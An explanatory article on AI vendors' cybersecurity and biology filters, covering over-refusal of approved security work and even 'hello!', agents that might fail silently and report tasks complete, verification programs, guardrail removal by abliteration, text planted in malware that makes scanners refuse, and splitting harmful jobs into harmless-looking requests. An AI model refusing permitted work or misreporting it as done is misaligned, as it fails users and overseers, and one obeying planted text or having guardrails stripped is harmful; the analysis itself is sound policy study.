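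Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but their rates imply that only about 5% of the conversations contained such words, so the comparison group was nearly everything else the students asked. The words also predicted refusals poorly. A predictor based only on whether a request contained them, or claimed authorization, scored 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. A customer therefore can't expect to avoid refusals only by removing a few alarming words.

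A student whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent might instead fail silently and report the task as complete. Telling the agent in its instructions that it is authorized to analyze threats might make it more likely to refuse.

Newer models still refuse approved security work. In *MobileCyBench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two hours at a time to attack 13 Android apps on the researchers' own test systems. The researchers had Anthropic's and OpenAI's approval for cybersecurity work, and tried each task twice.

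| Model | Approval | Runs with a refusal | Tasks with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's program | 24 of 96 | 14 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's program | 42 of 99 | 16 of 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's program | 0 of 86 | 18 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's program | 0 of 91 | 19 of 50 |
| GLM-5.2, a downloadable model | None needed | 0 of 99 | 10 of 50 |

The Claude agents produced 86 refusals in 66 runs, and 51 of those runs ended with a refusal. Eleven of the 66 still succeeded, because the agent had already saved a working attack or carried on after the refusal.

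Nobody ran the same tasks from an unapproved account, so it isn't clear how much Anthropic's approval helped. The tasks also involved building attacks, which vendors have more reason to block than malware analysis. The zeros for the other models are slightly uncertain, because the researchers searched those transcripts for common refusal phrases and could have missed unusual ones. Still, an approved customer who relied on Opus 5 would have been refused in two runs out of five.

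Mistaken blocks also affect people who aren't doing anything sensitive. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reports that Mike Famulare, a disease researcher, had nearly every session with Claude Fable 5 moved to a weaker model on the first message. In one session, that message was just "hello!" Another user had trouble editing a résumé for a security job. Only a better filter would help with errors like these, because people wouldn't think to apply to an approval program before sending ordinary messages.

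### Why vendors keep the filters strict

Anthropic's main argument is that in its tests, Fable 5, one of its strongest models, could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic also points out that harmful and beneficial work in biology can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that allowed everything with a plausible medical purpose would also allow a lot of dangerous work.

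Anthropic says that a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Instead, it blocked nearly all biology at launch so that everyone else could use the model sooner. That was a reasonable way to avoid a catastrophic mistake, but biologists bore most of the burden of an early release that mainly benefited other customers and Anthropic.

OpenAI makes a similar case about cybersecurity. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into attacks without step-by-step human direction. It was the first model to reach what OpenAI calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned before the launch that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity.

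The argument for keeping the guardrail is strongest when it blocks help that only the best models can give. If a weaker downloadable model would do the same job, blocking the request inconveniences defenders while attackers use the other model. Campbell and colleagues argue that in security work generally, attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, while defenders usually have to use what their employer allows. Their point applies well to routine malware analysis, but not to advanced attacks or biological weapons, where the strongest model may offer help that others can't.

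### Who can have a filter loosened?

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has looser filters, and customers can get it only through a verification program. Fable's filters seem to reduce performance only slightly on most work. On one scientific research benchmark reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the filters.

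Anthropic doesn't always get to decide who can use Mythos. It had to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time, then restored access for some US organizations after the US government approved. A company that had built a scanner on Mythos 5 would have needed another model at short notice.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers and covers Mythos and recent Opus and Sonnet models. The lowest tier, Defense Access, is the relevant one for scanners because it includes malware analysis. Individuals can apply with government identification, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle tier, Red Team Access, is for organizations that carry out authorized attacks to test defenses. It requires evidence of professional experience and allows up to 75 users. The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Every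 tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities.

Approval can be quick. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a block in Claude Code whose error message linked to an application form. Anthropic approved Helton a few days later. But Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion, and it is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These organizations may particularly need good malware analysis, since they attract state-backed attackers.

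OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs the program under the name Daybreak (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In the version for GPT-5.5, standard approval covered most defensive work, including malware analysis, and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had the fewest restrictions (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*). OpenAI added a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, when many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

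OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, as well as the risks. Approval doesn't always take effect automatically. With GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, the standard safeguards apply unless a program's request includes a setting for reduced refusals. Text planted in a file can't change that setting, but a developer could easily leave it out of the code that retries a failed request.

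Anyone who has a downloadable model's parameters can remove its guardrail, either by training the model further so that it stops refusing or by altering the parameters directly, which is known as abliteration. The founder of Abliteration.ai, a service that does this, told Claburn that people won't accept companies that "centralize control over their lives" and over what they can know. However, once someone who wants a weapon has downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back. Customers who choose a downloadable model may also get a less capable one. In *MobileCyBench*, GLM-5.2 never refused but succeeded about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

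| Arrangement | Who decides | What is loosened | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | Anthropic, for all customers | Nothing | Filters for cybersecurity, biology and other subjects |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Cybersecurity filters, to a degree that depends on the tier | Biology and other filters, and the prohibited uses |
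| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic | Biology filters | Anthropic's usage policy |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak | OpenAI | Cybersecurity refusals | Other safeguards and OpenAI's usage policies |
| OpenAI's special access for life science | OpenAI | Limits on detail in biology research | Blocks on weapons development |
| Downloadable model | Whoever has a copy | Anything the customer can train away | Nothing the developer can enforce on a private copy |

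Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how these programs let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security company that is refused access may have to compete with one that has it, and the vendor that refused it may sell security products of its own. Anthropic, for instance, runs its Claude Security product on Mythos 5.2. An independent body could hear appeals, but Anthropic's program only lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days.

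### Impostors and stolen accounts

Both vendors accept that some misuse will get through. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's checks work alongside its existing cybersecurity safeguards and aren't expected to prevent all misuse. Anthropic requires customers in its program to let it retain data so it can monitor for misuse, with exceptions for some organizations. Monitoring can catch an impostor who passed the initial checks, but only after the model has answered some requests.

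The Hades malware searched victims' computers for keys to AI services, and a key with loosened filters would be worth more to a thief. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, but a worm could use a stolen key within minutes. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for this tier, and customers' software will have to obtain temporary credentials instead. OpenAI requires individuals to use a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

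These measures make a copied password or key less useful. They offer less protection if malware is running on an approved user's computer, because the malware may be able to send requests from there. Companies can limit the damage by giving looser filters only to the people and programs that need them. Anthropic advises keeping each tier in its own workspace for the same reason.

### Does approval let a scanner read weapons text?

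Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity filters. The filters for other subjects, including biology, apply in every tier, so even a company with the highest approval should expect the biology filter to check the Hades comment as usual. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* likewise says that other safeguards still apply after approval.

Access for biologists wouldn't be a good substitute. A security company would have to present itself as a life science organization. The planted text is a request for weapons, and OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* still blocks answers connected with weapons development. GuardBreaker's comment was about nuclear weapons, so neither company's biology program would help.

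Approval could still help if the malware itself sets off the filter. Cohen's tests didn't separate the malware's effect from the comment's, so they can't show whether Defense Access would have made Claude's blocks less likely.

*A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* criticizes the approval programs because checking a customer's identity doesn't help the model tell whether a weapons request is an instruction or part of a malicious file. A stranger's comment can still block a scan run by an honest, vetted analyst.

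This is right about the current programs, but verification could still help. The vendor could record on a verified account that a workspace only scans files, and then check that workspace's answers instead of its input. The customer wouldn't need the biology filter removed, and someone who stole the account would gain much less than from a model with no filter. Neither company describes such an option in its program.

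Companies that sell scanners face another obstacle, because Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only a customer's own systems. A security company needs separate approval for each product. In early October, Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing applications for products such as scanners, but it now reviews them for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Such a scanner could give its users a verdict, but not the model's explanation word for word. Under OpenAI's rules, customers may not extend Trusted Access to products they provide to others. The restriction makes sense, because otherwise anyone could buy a scanner and use it to reach a model with looser filters. But many companies get their malware scanning from these products.

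### Judging the request instead of the customer

In February 2026, Linder, Segal and colleagues at the AI security company Irregular proposed a way to make fewer mistakes without relying on the user's identity. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, they argue that a vendor should compare how much an answer could help an attacker with how much it could help a defender, and should ignore the user's stated purpose because anyone can lie about it.

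In one example, three leading models received two requests to search an Amazon cloud account for files that might contain passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but the models refused one and complied with the other.

The researchers had security experts rate a range of requests, then looked for pairs that seemed similar but deserved different decisions. They kept revising the ratings until these separated most such pairs, and ended up with five. They don't rate a malware scan as such, but it would probably do well:

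| Rating | What it estimates | Likely result for a malware scan |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or minimal |
| Offensive risk | How much harm that attack could do | Low |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer shows | Moderate to high |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant |
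| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people make such requests | Common |

For the first rating, the experts considered how much work an attacker would have left. A model asked to find flaws in a private program does little of the attacker's work. It does more if asked to write code that exploits those flaws, and nearly all of it if asked to find targets and run that code.

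A vendor can turn the ratings into rules. The strictest example in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Even this rule would probably allow a malware scan for anyone, not just approved customers. An impostor would therefore gain nothing by claiming to be a defender, and an honest customer wouldn't have to apply for an exemption.

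The ratings would help with planted text only if the filter applied them to the scanner's task. Someone has to decide that the request is to judge the file and that the weapons text is just part of its contents. Experts can do this easily, but Linder and colleagues don't say how a vendor would rate requests automatically. A model rating them would have to read the planted comment, which might mislead it. The framework also covers only cybersecurity, so a separate biology filter could still stop the scan.

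Attackers can also split a harmful job into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example. To catch this, the vendor has to look at a customer's requests together. Expert raters can also disagree, as they did about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database.

Some work will still need approved access. A team that tests a company's defenses may need the same working attack as a criminal, and the vendor can't tell from the request which of them is asking. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their ratings with several levels of identity checks. That seems the best use of both methods, because the vendor would have to verify only customers whose requests are dangerous in the wrong hands. Malware scans would rarely require this check.

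### Filters that customers can't see

A customer can't ask for an exemption from a filter that the vendor has hidden. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden safeguards for requests about developing advanced AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's technical report disclosing them. Anthropic could make the answers less effective by altering a user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a slightly retrained version. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

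Fable 5's visible filters, by contrast, fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures use different units and cover different subjects, so they can't be used to work out how much narrower a hidden filter can be. But they are consistent with Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison, that a hidden filter can be narrower than one people can probe, and so cause very few false positives.

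Nobody outside Anthropic could check the false positives. A user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the safeguard had caused it or the model had made a mistake. Honest users who were wrongly flagged didn't know it, so they couldn't rephrase the request, switch models or complain. Those who knew about the safeguard from the technical report also had reason to suspect it when the model had only made an ordinary mistake.

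Anthropic called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible within days of the launch. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Researchers could now see when the filter had fired, but Anthropic's statement didn't offer them a way to apply for an exemption.
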